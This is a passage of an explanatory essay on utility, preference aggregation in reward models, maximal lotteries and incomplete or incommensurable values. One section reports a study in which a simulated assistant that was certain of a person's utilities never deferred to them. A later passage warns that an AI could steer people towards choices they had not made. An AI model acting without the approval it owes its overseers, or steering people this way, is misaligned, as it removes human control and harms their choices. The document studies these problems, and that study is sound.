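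Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world. Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the mathematician Robert Aumann objected with the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet on her survival to a coin bet he thinks he is equally likely to win, only because he would have little use for the money if she died. If we assume that money is worth the same to him either way, we will conclude that he is more confident of her survival than he is.

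Asking the person how likely rain is would separate the two explanations, if they answered honestly. Measuring their preference between $1 in rain and $1 in dry weather, using lotteries with stated odds, would also work. But those lotteries could only be hypothetical, because offering them for real would require controlling the weather.

### Writing the conditions into the outcomes

The standard repair, which Broome used for the car buyer, is to describe the outcomes more fully. "A dollar in rain" and "a dollar in dry weather" become two outcomes with separate utilities. Likewise, taking the last apple and taking one of two apples become different outcomes, so Sen's guest can consistently prefer nothing to the last apple and one of two apples to nothing.

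The earlier objection was that we can explain away any cycle if we are free to redescribe the outcomes. Suppose a person compares every pair from a list of ten options. If we treat each option as a different outcome in each pair, the 45 comparisons involve 90 outcomes, and each outcome appears only once. We can then fit any set of answers, including cycles, but the resulting scale will not predict anything.

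In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he had the chance to go mountaineering. If it is rational to care about this, staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and his preferences don't form a cycle. If it isn't, the two outcomes are the same and Maurice is irrational.

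Under Broome's restriction, some patterns of choice count as inconsistent again. But someone has to judge which distinctions are rational to care about, so choices alone no longer settle whether an agent is consistent. Some redescribed outcomes also can't be compared by choice. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home after refusing only Rome and staying at home after refusing only the mountains, because putting both on one menu changes what he would be refusing.

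For prediction, a researcher can use a weaker restriction by deciding which distinctions count before collecting the data and applying them to every option. If the guest loses a fixed amount of utility by taking the last of anything, the same loss should predict their choices about cakes and chairs. The researcher can then test this assumption against choices from new menus, which may contradict it.

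### What one score does with a divided group

Preference datasets usually combine choices from many people, and the reward model has no input identifying who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and random lapses of judgement.

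They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up, a Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each option ranks the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count, a measure also used in voting, is its average win rate against the options on the list. As described earlier, the best-fitting scores make each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. When all pairs are equally likely, a higher score means more expected wins, so the option with more wins must have the higher score.

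Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although A wins both its contests by 60 to 40. The fitted scores imply that A beats B only 42% of the time. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option as tying with itself, which changes the averages for A and B to 57% and 63% but not their order.)

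The scale now depends on which responses are compared, even though nobody's preferences change. If we remove C, A scores higher than B. If we put C back and add three paraphrases of A that everyone considers equally good, A's average win rate is 54% and B's is 52%, so A is ahead again. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this is a practical problem for language models, which often produce many wordings of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers must first decide how to measure closeness.

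B isn't obviously the wrong winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, and 40% of people rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. Knowing which option has the higher average utility might settle the matter, if utilities can be compared between people, but the rankings are compatible with either answer.

| Who cares more | Utilities of A, B, C for the 60% | Utilities of A, B, C for the 40% | Average for A | Average for B |
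|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| The 40% | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Both rows produce identical comparisons. In the first row, Bradley–Terry ranks B above A, although both the majority and the average utility favour A. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only pooled comparisons can always recover even the order of the average utilities.

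They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and greatly harms the students who need the money. Borda count has this effect because it depends only on where each person ranks an option, not on how much they care about it. That can disadvantage people with a great deal at stake, but it also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from dominating everyone else.

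Pooling does less harm when the disagreement is random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank the options by average utility if each option's utility varies around its average independently and in the same way for every option. The Pell Grant's utility doesn't vary in the same way, because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about other advice.

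To tell noise from disagreement, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person. A win rate of 50% could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal factions strongly disagree. If each annotator judges the pair on two occasions, indifferent people will agree with themselves about half the time, while faction members will nearly always do so. For models in which utility is a weighted sum of known features, Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish indifference from a split, but two per annotator can, under mild conditions, identify how many people have each set of preferences.

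Annotators can also exploit the voting rule. In the example, if the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

### When one person is divided

A single person can have several conflicting priorities. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model someone helping to design a rule for automated decisions, such as whom a runaway trolley should spare. The person may want the rule to save as many people as possible, protect their family and avoid putting most of the harm on one group. Each priority has a weight and gives a complete, transitive ranking of the possible rules.

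In Flanigan and Si's model, a person comparing two options adds up the weighted support for each one separately. Suppose the support is 0.45 against 0.40 in one comparison and 0.05 against 0 in another. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, which is 0.05 both times, so it gives both comparisons the same win rate. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person making the first comparison is in conflict, as when choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers. A person making the second is close to indifferent, as when choosing whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model with equal spreads are special cases of their model, in which conflict and indifference never occur and no priority depends on what the rule does in other cases.

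That last restriction rules out many ideas of fairness. Suppose a rule must give each of two equally valuable goods to either Ann or Bob. Someone puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favouring Ann, who is family. When this person is asked who should get the first good, equality favours Bob if Ann gets the second good and Ann if Bob gets it. If they weigh both possibilities equally, equality cancels out and they choose Ann because she is family. The same happens when they are asked about the second good, so a system that learns from these answers will give both goods to Ann. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.10, while giving one good to each is worth 0.95.

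Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, no number of comparisons about single cases can reveal its weight. The proof assumes that the person treats all ways of handling the other cases the same. If the question specified who was getting the second good, the answer would reveal the concern for equality, and so would a direct choice between whole rules. This is the earlier repair of writing a condition of choice into the options.

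Conflicting priorities can lead a learner to worse decisions even when every priority can be applied one case at a time. Flanigan and Si simulated people with 40 different sets of weights on five features. When undecided but forced to choose, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. Its decisions lost 0.5% to 2.6% of the utility at stake on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases. The largest of these worst-case losses occurred when people favoured candidates like themselves.

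Letting simulated people report that they were undecided also made learning faster. In one setting, after 25 questions, a learner that used these reports lost an average of 0.03% of the utility at stake. A learner that forced choices lost 1.2%, even though its assumptions about noise were exactly right, and one that discarded the undecided answers lost 1.8%. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the competing considerations are nearly balanced. But the simulated people reported indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the option to avoid thinking. It is a separate question whether a person in conflict has no preference or has one that is hard to find.

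### Keeping a distribution or several scales

Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context by giving each response a distribution of scores. In one version, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response and is trained using Thurstone's formula for uncorrelated draws with unequal spreads. A wide distribution can mean that people disagree about the response or judge it by different standards.

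They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. To measure hidden context, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. A low share alone wouldn't prove that people had used different standards, though, because careless answers also widen the distributions.

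The distributions can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did so 32.1% of the time when they used its average score, but 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of each distribution. This version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from penalising disputed answers, so a response can also lose because a few people dislike it.

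If researchers know which standard or group each comparison came from, they can fit a separate scale for each one. This avoids the unintended compromise in a pooled score, but a system that must choose one response still has to combine the scales. Adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score requires an exchange rate between their units, and neither set of comparisons provides one. Someone must either choose the rate or collect comparisons that weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

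### Choosing without a score

Voting rules can select a response without assigning any scores. An option that beats every other by a majority is called the Condorcet winner. In the example where Bradley–Terry selects B, the Condorcet winner is A. But a group may have no Condorcet winner, because its majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member's preferences are transitive. Suppose 40% of people rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. Then A beats B with 65%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%.

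A maximal lottery handles such cycles by choosing an option at random, with probabilities set so that the chosen option beats any rival at least half the time on average. If the lottery picks the rival itself, that counts as half a win. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to papers by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. For a cycle of three options, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins here are 30 points for A over B, 50 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against A, for example, it wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 60% = 50% of the time.

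A maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Adding exact copies of an option splits that option's probability among them and leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. For these reasons, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends maximal lotteries for training language models. A related method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model against versions of itself until no rival policy produces responses that people prefer more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues caution that near-copies can still change a maximal lottery. Drawing on work by Dai and Fleisig, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises another difficulty. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible responses and changes as researchers collect data.

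Maximal lotteries also don't solve the problem of groups with different preferences, because they pool everyone's votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, Model 1 beats the other two and Model 2 beats Model 3, all by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers' votes are the same except that Model 3 beats Model 1 by that margin, so their majority preferences form a cycle. If 51% of voters are English speakers, the maximal lottery always picks Model 1. If 49% are, it picks Model 1 and Model 3 about half the time each and almost never picks Model 2.

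Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the lowest win rate against any rival in any group. In this example, the robust lottery picks Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third of the time. It wins at least 40% of the time against every model in both groups, whereas always picking Model 1 would win only 20% of the time against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. They also applied the method to votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing language models, and divided users into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over four models and had a higher worst-case win rate. The guarantee covers only groups identified in advance, so an unidentified group within one of those four could still do badly.

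## Can values that lack a common measure be placed on one scale?

A group can lack a single scale because its members disagree, but one person can also lack one if the things they care about have no common measure. Someone choosing between law and music may care about income, security, beauty and self-expression without having a rate at which they would trade one for another. Many philosophers think that in some choices like this, neither option is better, nor are they equally good. If they are right, giving each career a score in such a case will produce a ranking that the person doesn't have.

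Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the word "incommensurable" to Greek mathematics. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but the diagonal is longer, so incommensurable things can still be ranked.

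Values that lack a common measure, such as income and beauty, can still fit on one utility scale, because the scale is based on how a person ranks options, such as careers, and lotteries over those options. But if a person neither ranks two options nor finds them equally good, their preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function can represent those preferences.

### The small-improvement argument

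The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, any improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. But if the law firm offered another $1,000 a year, the legal career would improve and still not seem better than the musical one. The two original careers therefore can't have been equally good.

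Raz published this in 1986, but R. Duncan Luce had presented a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

A sceptic could say that one of the careers is always better, even if only slightly. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, answers this kind of doubt by varying the pay. A legal career that pays almost nothing is worse than the musical career, and one that pays millions is better. If one of the two always had to be better, a single extra dollar somewhere in between would turn a legal career that is worse than music into one that is better. Chang finds this hard to believe and concludes that some legal careers are neither better nor worse than music. Her argument makes this intermediate stage plausible, but it doesn't remove sudden changes altogether, because some dollar must still turn a legal career that is not better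 than music into one that is.

### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. Chang accepts that neither is better and that they aren't equally good, but thinks we can still compare them. To argue for this, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so can be compared with him. Chang argues that a small improvement in one respect can't make two comparable people incomparable, so we can work back up the series and compare Michelangelo with Mozart too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, she concludes that there must be a fourth, which she calls being "on a par".

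Options on a par differ in value, but neither is better. Chang compares this difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is the same in either direction. She also suggests representing the difference between two options by a range of numbers. If the whole range is above zero, the first option is better, and if the range extends to both sides of zero, the options are on a par.

Chang's series resembles the famous bad argument that nobody is bald because one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not. She replies that comparability, unlike baldness, does not come in degrees. This does not seem enough to refute Raz, who could say that comparability ends abruptly at some sculptor in the series, just as Chang must say that "less creative than Mozart" stops being true abruptly at some sculptor.

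John Broome thinks the trouble is that "better" is vague. If we rank legal careers from worst to best and compare each with the same musical career, some are clearly worse, some are clearly better, and for those in the middle neither verdict seems right. Raz holds that for all of these middle careers it is false that law is better and false that music is better. Broome holds that both statements are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

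Broome's argument relies on the "collapsing principle" that if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law is better. If Raz were right about the zone, its edges should be blurred, because "better" is vague. Near the top edge there would be legal careers for which it is false that music is better, but neither true nor false that law is. The principle implies that all of these careers are better than music, which makes the edge sharp. Broome concludes that no such zone exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle. A simpler defence of the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we need neither incomparability nor a fourth relation. Chang replies that the small-improvement argument starts with pairs for which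 it is false, and not merely unclear, that either is better, but Broome disputes that any such pairs exist.

There may also be a true ranking that the chooser doesn't know. The philosopher Donald Regan objected to Raz that someone can reasonably show no preference because they are unsure of the facts or of how much the values matter. Ignorance of the facts can't be the whole explanation. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still not know what to do. Ignorance about values is harder to rule out, because nobody can give the student full information about values.

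### What forced choices would show

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a career in law and one in music, and picks each half the time. They pick law with a raise over law without it 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry gives law and music the same score, so it predicts that law with the raise will also beat music 95% of the time. Twenty choices between law with the raise and music would usually be enough to test this, since the model predicts about 19 wins for law, while someone whose choice the raise didn't affect would pick law about 10 times.

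If music still beat improved law about 50% of the time, that would be strong evidence against Bradley–Terry. It would also violate Debreu's quadruple condition. Law beats music half the time, which is how often improved law would beat an identical copy of itself. Because these rates are equal, the condition requires law to beat improved law at least as often as music does. But law beats improved law only 5% of the time, and music would beat it about 50% of the time. So there would be no scale on which equal win rates always mean equal gaps.

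One utility scale could still account for these choices if the noise varied between pairs, as Thurstone's original formula allows. For example, law and music could each have a mean utility of 0 and improved law a mean of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 for all three. If the draws for the two legal careers have a correlation of 0.993 and the draw for music is independent, improved law beats law 95% of the time but beats music only 56% of the time. As with the red and blue buses, the two similar options share most of their noise. The test therefore counts only against a single scale with the same independent noise for every option.

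Nor can the test decide between the philosophical views.

| View | How law and music are related | Why a small raise leaves the choice open |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Neither better, nor worse, nor equally good | The raise improves law without creating a ranking |
| Parity | On a par | Law and music differ too much in kind for the raise to favour law |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | The raise leaves law in the zone where "better" has no clear answer |
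| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but the chooser doesn't know | The raise is small compared with the chooser's doubts |

All four explanations are compatible with a choice rate that stays near 50% after the raise. Ignorance can at least be tested further, because learning more about the two careers should often shift the choices. But an agent that assigned precise probabilities to every possibility, and found the careers exactly equal in expected value, would choose law after the raise, because law's expected value would then be higher. Ignorance therefore explains the pattern only if the agent's probabilities are imprecise or its estimates are noisy.

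Ordinary fitting hides the pattern. Suppose researchers collect 100 comparisons of each pair and fit Bradley–Terry.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Rate from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Improved law over law | 95% | 79% |
| Improved law over music | 50% | 66% |
| Music over law | 50% | 66% |

The fitted scores are 0 for law, 0.66 for music and 1.33 for improved law, so music appears better than law and worse than improved law. The person's choices show neither preference. Music's position also depends on which other options are included. If we add a third legal career that beats improved law 95% of the time, nearly always beats the original legal career, and ties with music, then music's lead over the original rises from 0.66 to about 1.2, even though the person's choices between those two have not changed.

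### Ranking options only when every utility function agrees

We can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. One option ranks above another only if every function in the set gives it the higher utility. If every function gives the options the same utility, they are equally good. If the functions disagree, the options have no ranking.

For example, suppose the musical career scores 4 for pay and 8 for fulfilment, and every legal career scores 4 for fulfilment. The person thinks pay should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, but no weight in that range seems more correct than the others. The musical career is worth 6.4 if pay gets 40% and 5.6 if it gets 60%.

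| Legal career | Pay score | Value if pay has 40% | Value if pay has 60% | Compared with music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly paid | 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | Worse |
| Original | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 | No ranking |
| Improved | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | No ranking |
| Very well paid | 11 | 6.8 | 8.2 | Better |

The improved legal career is better than the original at every weight, but neither legal career ranks above or below music, which is the small-improvement pattern. A large enough improvement would place the legal career above music, since any legal career with a pay score above 10 beats music at every permitted weight.

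Each philosophical view can use this formalism but interpret the weights differently, as trade-offs that are all reasonable, ways of making "better" precise, or guesses at one correct trade-off. On Chang's model, the difference between the original legal career and music runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so the two are on a par.

The set also changes what lotteries can measure. The person may now prefer neither the lottery nor the sure outcome across a range of probabilities, and asking more questions will not narrow that range.

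### What this means for AI systems

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use these ideas to criticise reward functions. A reward function assigns one number to each outcome, and any two numbers are either equal or ordered, so it cannot represent a pair of outcomes that a person neither ranks nor finds equal. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments that found such incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. They also warn that an AI system with complete preferences might reliably steer people towards particular careers or social arrangements before those people had formed a preference between them.

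The point about numbers is correct, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also claim that utility functions assume values are always commensurable. That is too strong if "incommensurable" only means lacking a common unit. A utility function assumes that every pair of options has a ranking or a tie. How much harm this approximation does depends on how often people have gaps in their preferences and how much is at stake when they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are typically willing to trade off their values within a particular context, such as a well-defined task, and a single reward function may work well enough there.

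*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that current AI agents can't detect incomparable options, which it calls incommensurable. Engineers usually handle several objectives in one of two ways. They either add the objectives up with fixed weights, which always produces a ranking or a tie, or keep every option that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Pareto optimality is too weak to identify hard choices, because options can pass this test even when the choice between them isn't hard. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, because only one of them includes cake. So can two baskets of fruit that someone finds exactly equal.

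Wang also argues that choices are an unreliable guide to values when people have no preference. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only by thinking the choice through. Repeating the question does not always reveal which. If Lisbon is the more familiar city and the person always picks the familiar option when torn, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices will imply an extremely strong preference that the person does not have.

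Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree about it. This is another form of the set of utility functions, and it suggests that a system built from optimisers can avoid the limitation if it doesn't rely on a single ranking. The proposal is untested and doesn't specify which weights to include. If developers train several reward models on the same forced choices, the models may disagree only because the data are sparse, in which case their disagreement would measure uncertainty about people's preferences. To identify incommensurability, someone would have to judge which trade-offs are reasonable.

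### Does forcing a choice make a rational judge look irrational?

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who has two utility functions and ranks options only when both agree. If forced to choose when the functions disagree, the person combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. An observer who assumes that everyone has a single utility function will see the person reverse their choices and attribute this to error.

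We can apply their model to the two careers by letting the weight on pay vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The person then picks law over music half the time and improved law over music about 62% of the time. The person almost always picks improved law over law, because more pay is better at any positive weight. The apparent error rate is high when the two values conflict and almost zero when they don't.

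The result supports the claim only if we accept that a person with this pattern really has incomplete preferences. In the model, the weight varies around an average, which represents the weight the person intends to use. At a weight of 50%, law and music are both worth 6 and improved law is worth 6.25, which is a complete ranking. The formula Benavoli and colleagues derive is Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each pair. The same data could therefore come from someone who has complete preferences but applies them inconsistently. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of resolving conflicts also make a rational person look error-prone, so their conclusion doesn't depend on this mechanism.

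Mistaking conflict for error matters if an AI assistant uses its estimate of human error to decide when to ask for approval. Suppose the assistant is certain that an action is worth 1 and that doing nothing is worth 0, but expects the person to decide wrongly one time in ten. Asking is worth only 0.9, so the assistant acts without asking. If it instead thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, acting without asking is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so it asks.

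Benavoli and colleagues prove general versions of both results. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that relied on a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred to the person. Forced choices make the first situation worse because they inflate the apparent error rate. The second shows that an assistant can have a reason to ask even when it models people as having complete preferences, as long as it is uncertain enough about them.

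### Does the mind have a common currency?

The arguments so far concern what is better or what a rational person would prefer. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people don't actually choose by a universal scale of value. In their example, a university must appoint one of two researchers. One has an h-index (a measure of how often a researcher's work is cited) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. They hold that there is no common scale for deciding whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The university can instead choose by research alone, by teaching alone, or by counting how many criteria each candidate wins.

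Counting wins needs only the order of the options on each criterion, but it can make the choice between two options depend on which others are available. Walasek and Brown describe three apartments ranked on seven criteria. Apartment 1 comes first on three criteria, and the others come first on two each, so Apartment 1 wins. If Apartment 2 becomes unavailable, Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on four of the seven criteria and wins instead. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining several people's rankings can avoid all problems of this kind while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown apply his theorem to one person's separate values.

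Walasek and Brown use the lack of a common scale to explain why people's choices are so inconsistent. They cite a finding that what people pay to relieve pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. If people could convert pain and money into the same units, pricing pain should be easy. But Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that people have no common scale, and their evidence has other explanations. People may have a common scale but convert values into it badly, or give different features more weight as their attention shifts.

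Walasek and Brown expect many inconsistencies to disappear if an experimenter tells people which value matters, such as battery life when choosing a phone. That would not distinguish the theories, because someone with a common currency would also be consistent when only battery life matters and there is no trade-off to make.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives an example on the other side. A pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection, and treating it would raise her chance of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests that she can weigh the two risks. Walasek and Brown reply that simple rules can produce the same choice without any weighing. One such rule is to ignore very small risks. An experiment could vary the danger of the infection and ask people for the highest risk of miscarriage they would accept. That limit should rise with the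 danger if people weigh the risks, and stay the same if they use a fixed cutoff.

A similar dispute concerns brain scans. Activity in some brain regions tracks how much people value money, food and attractive faces, which many neuroscientists take as evidence of a common currency. Walasek and Brown point out that the activity could instead track how well an option serves whatever goal the person has at the time.

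### Does a rational agent have to fill the gaps?

The main argument that rationality requires complete preferences is another money pump. Suppose an agent prefers improved law to law but doesn't rank music against either. It starts with improved law and may swap it for music, since it doesn't prefer improved law to music. It may then swap music for law, since it doesn't prefer music to law. It ends up with law, although it prefers improved law and would have refused to trade one for the other directly.

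This pump is weaker than the one for transitivity, because the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that had given up improved law for music would then refuse to swap music for law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen has formalised this reply with a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

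The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that holds music will refuse law if it once gave up improved law, but may accept law otherwise. Johan Gustafsson, who developed the money pump for completeness, relies on a principle that excludes this, namely that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. It isn't obvious why a rational agent should accept that principle if remembering past offers protects it from losses. For anyone collecting data, the rule means that earlier offers are part of the conditions under which each choice is made.

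Even if a money-pump argument succeeds, it shows only that agents ought to have complete preferences. The people who label AI data may still lack them, and the argument doesn't determine how they would rank the options they currently can't compare.

A more practical reply is that agents have to choose anyway. Wang describes a study of rules for allocating donated livers. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency, minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. Once the penalty is set, the rule determines who receives each liver. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distances and how sick the recipients were. They discarded policies that did worse on one measure without doing better on another, and left the final decision to policymakers. The rule gives every patient a score, but people chose the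 exchange rate between urgency and distance rather than finding it in the data. A reward model that balances several values needs a similar decision, which may go unnoticed if the balance comes from forced choices.

Economists can also reply that a utility scale doesn't have to describe anything in a person's mind or values as long as it predicts their choices. This is a good defence of a scale whose predictions hold up, but not of the Bradley–Terry scores for the two careers, which predict that improved law will beat music 66% of the time instead of 50%. Thurstone's model with correlated noise could make much better predictions, and we might not need to know whether the person's preferences are complete to forecast their choices. But training uses the scores to decide what a system should do, and predicting arbitrary choices well doesn't give a system a reason to favour either option.

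### Recording "cannot compare"

Researchers can let people decline to choose. In Benavoli and colleagues' formulation, a person sees a set of options and returns every one they would not reject. If the options are A and B, returning only A means they prefer A, and returning both means they reject neither. In one simulation, 100 such answers about 60 options were used to recover a simulated person's two utility functions, up to changes that preserve each function's order. The simulated person followed the assumed rule exactly, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with real judges.

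Wang objects that people can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and that training enough experts to do so would be impractical and undemocratic. This is a good objection to a button labelled "incommensurable", but a weaker one to a button labelled "I can't choose", because researchers can investigate the reason with a follow-up question. If someone can't choose between A and B, the researchers can make a small but clearly noticeable improvement to A and ask again. If the person now chooses A, they were probably close to indifferent. If they still can't choose, exact indifference is unlikely to be the reason.

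Some people can't choose because they fail to notice small differences. Suppose someone has a single utility scale but can distinguish two options only if their utilities differ by more than 1. A has a utility of 0, B has a utility of 0.5, and a small improvement raises A to 1.1. The person can tell improved A from A but can't tell either of them from B, so remaining undecided after one small improvement is consistent with this explanation. A second improvement raises A to 2.2, which is noticeably better than B. In this model, two improvements that are each noticeable on their own always settle the choice, so someone who remains undecided after several does not fit it.

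Follow-up questions still would not show whether A and B are incomparable, on a par or vaguely related, or whether the person is deeply unsure which is better. The distinction may not matter for a reward model, because in each case the person has not endorsed a ranking, and a developer can record that without settling the philosophical question. The drawbacks are that developers must ask extra questions and that people may, as noted earlier, use the option to avoid thinking.

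The model must also be able to represent these answers. If developers count "I can't choose" as half a win for each option, 100 such answers about law and music have the same effect on Bradley–Terry as 50 wins each. Music again gets a score halfway between law and improved law, and the model loses the difference between being unable to choose and being evenly split. Developers can preserve that difference by using a set of utility functions in which at least one favours each option. When the functions disagree, the system can ask the person, present both options, or follow an openly chosen tie-breaking rule.

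## What if a value rules alternatives out instead of outweighing them?

Someone who can't decide between law and music takes both careers seriously, but there are other options that people won't consider at all. If you asked how much money it would take for them to betray a friend, many people wouldn't try to think of a figure.

A chooser may pass over an option without weighing it against the others. Their values may rule it out, or they may never have had it or noticed it, even though an observer assumes they did. A method that infers utilities from choices will still treat the choice as if the chooser had weighed the option and found it worse.

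### Why a very low utility is the wrong description

Suppose researchers offer someone $10, then $1,000, then $1 million to betray a friend, and the person refuses every time. We could say that betrayal has a very low utility. If each extra dollar is worth the same to this person, the refusals show that betrayal would lose them more utility than $1 million would add. Refusing larger offers would raise this lower bound without ever showing how much utility betrayal would lose them at most.

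Bradley–Terry has the same problem because an unbroken run of refusals gives a finite gap only if researchers penalise large scores. With the penalty used earlier, ten refusals of the same offer give a gap of 2.13, a hundred give 3.91 and a thousand give 5.83. These gaps depend on the penalty and the number of times researchers asked, not on whether the offer was $10 or $1 million.

No finite list of refusals can prove that the person would also refuse the next offer. But assigning betrayal a low utility also has implications for how they should treat small risks of it. Suppose betraying the friend is as bad for this person as losing $1 billion. They should then turn down a job worth an extra $900,000 if it brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying the friend, because that chance is equivalent to an expected loss of $1 million. Plenty of people who would never betray a friend for money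 would take the job.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

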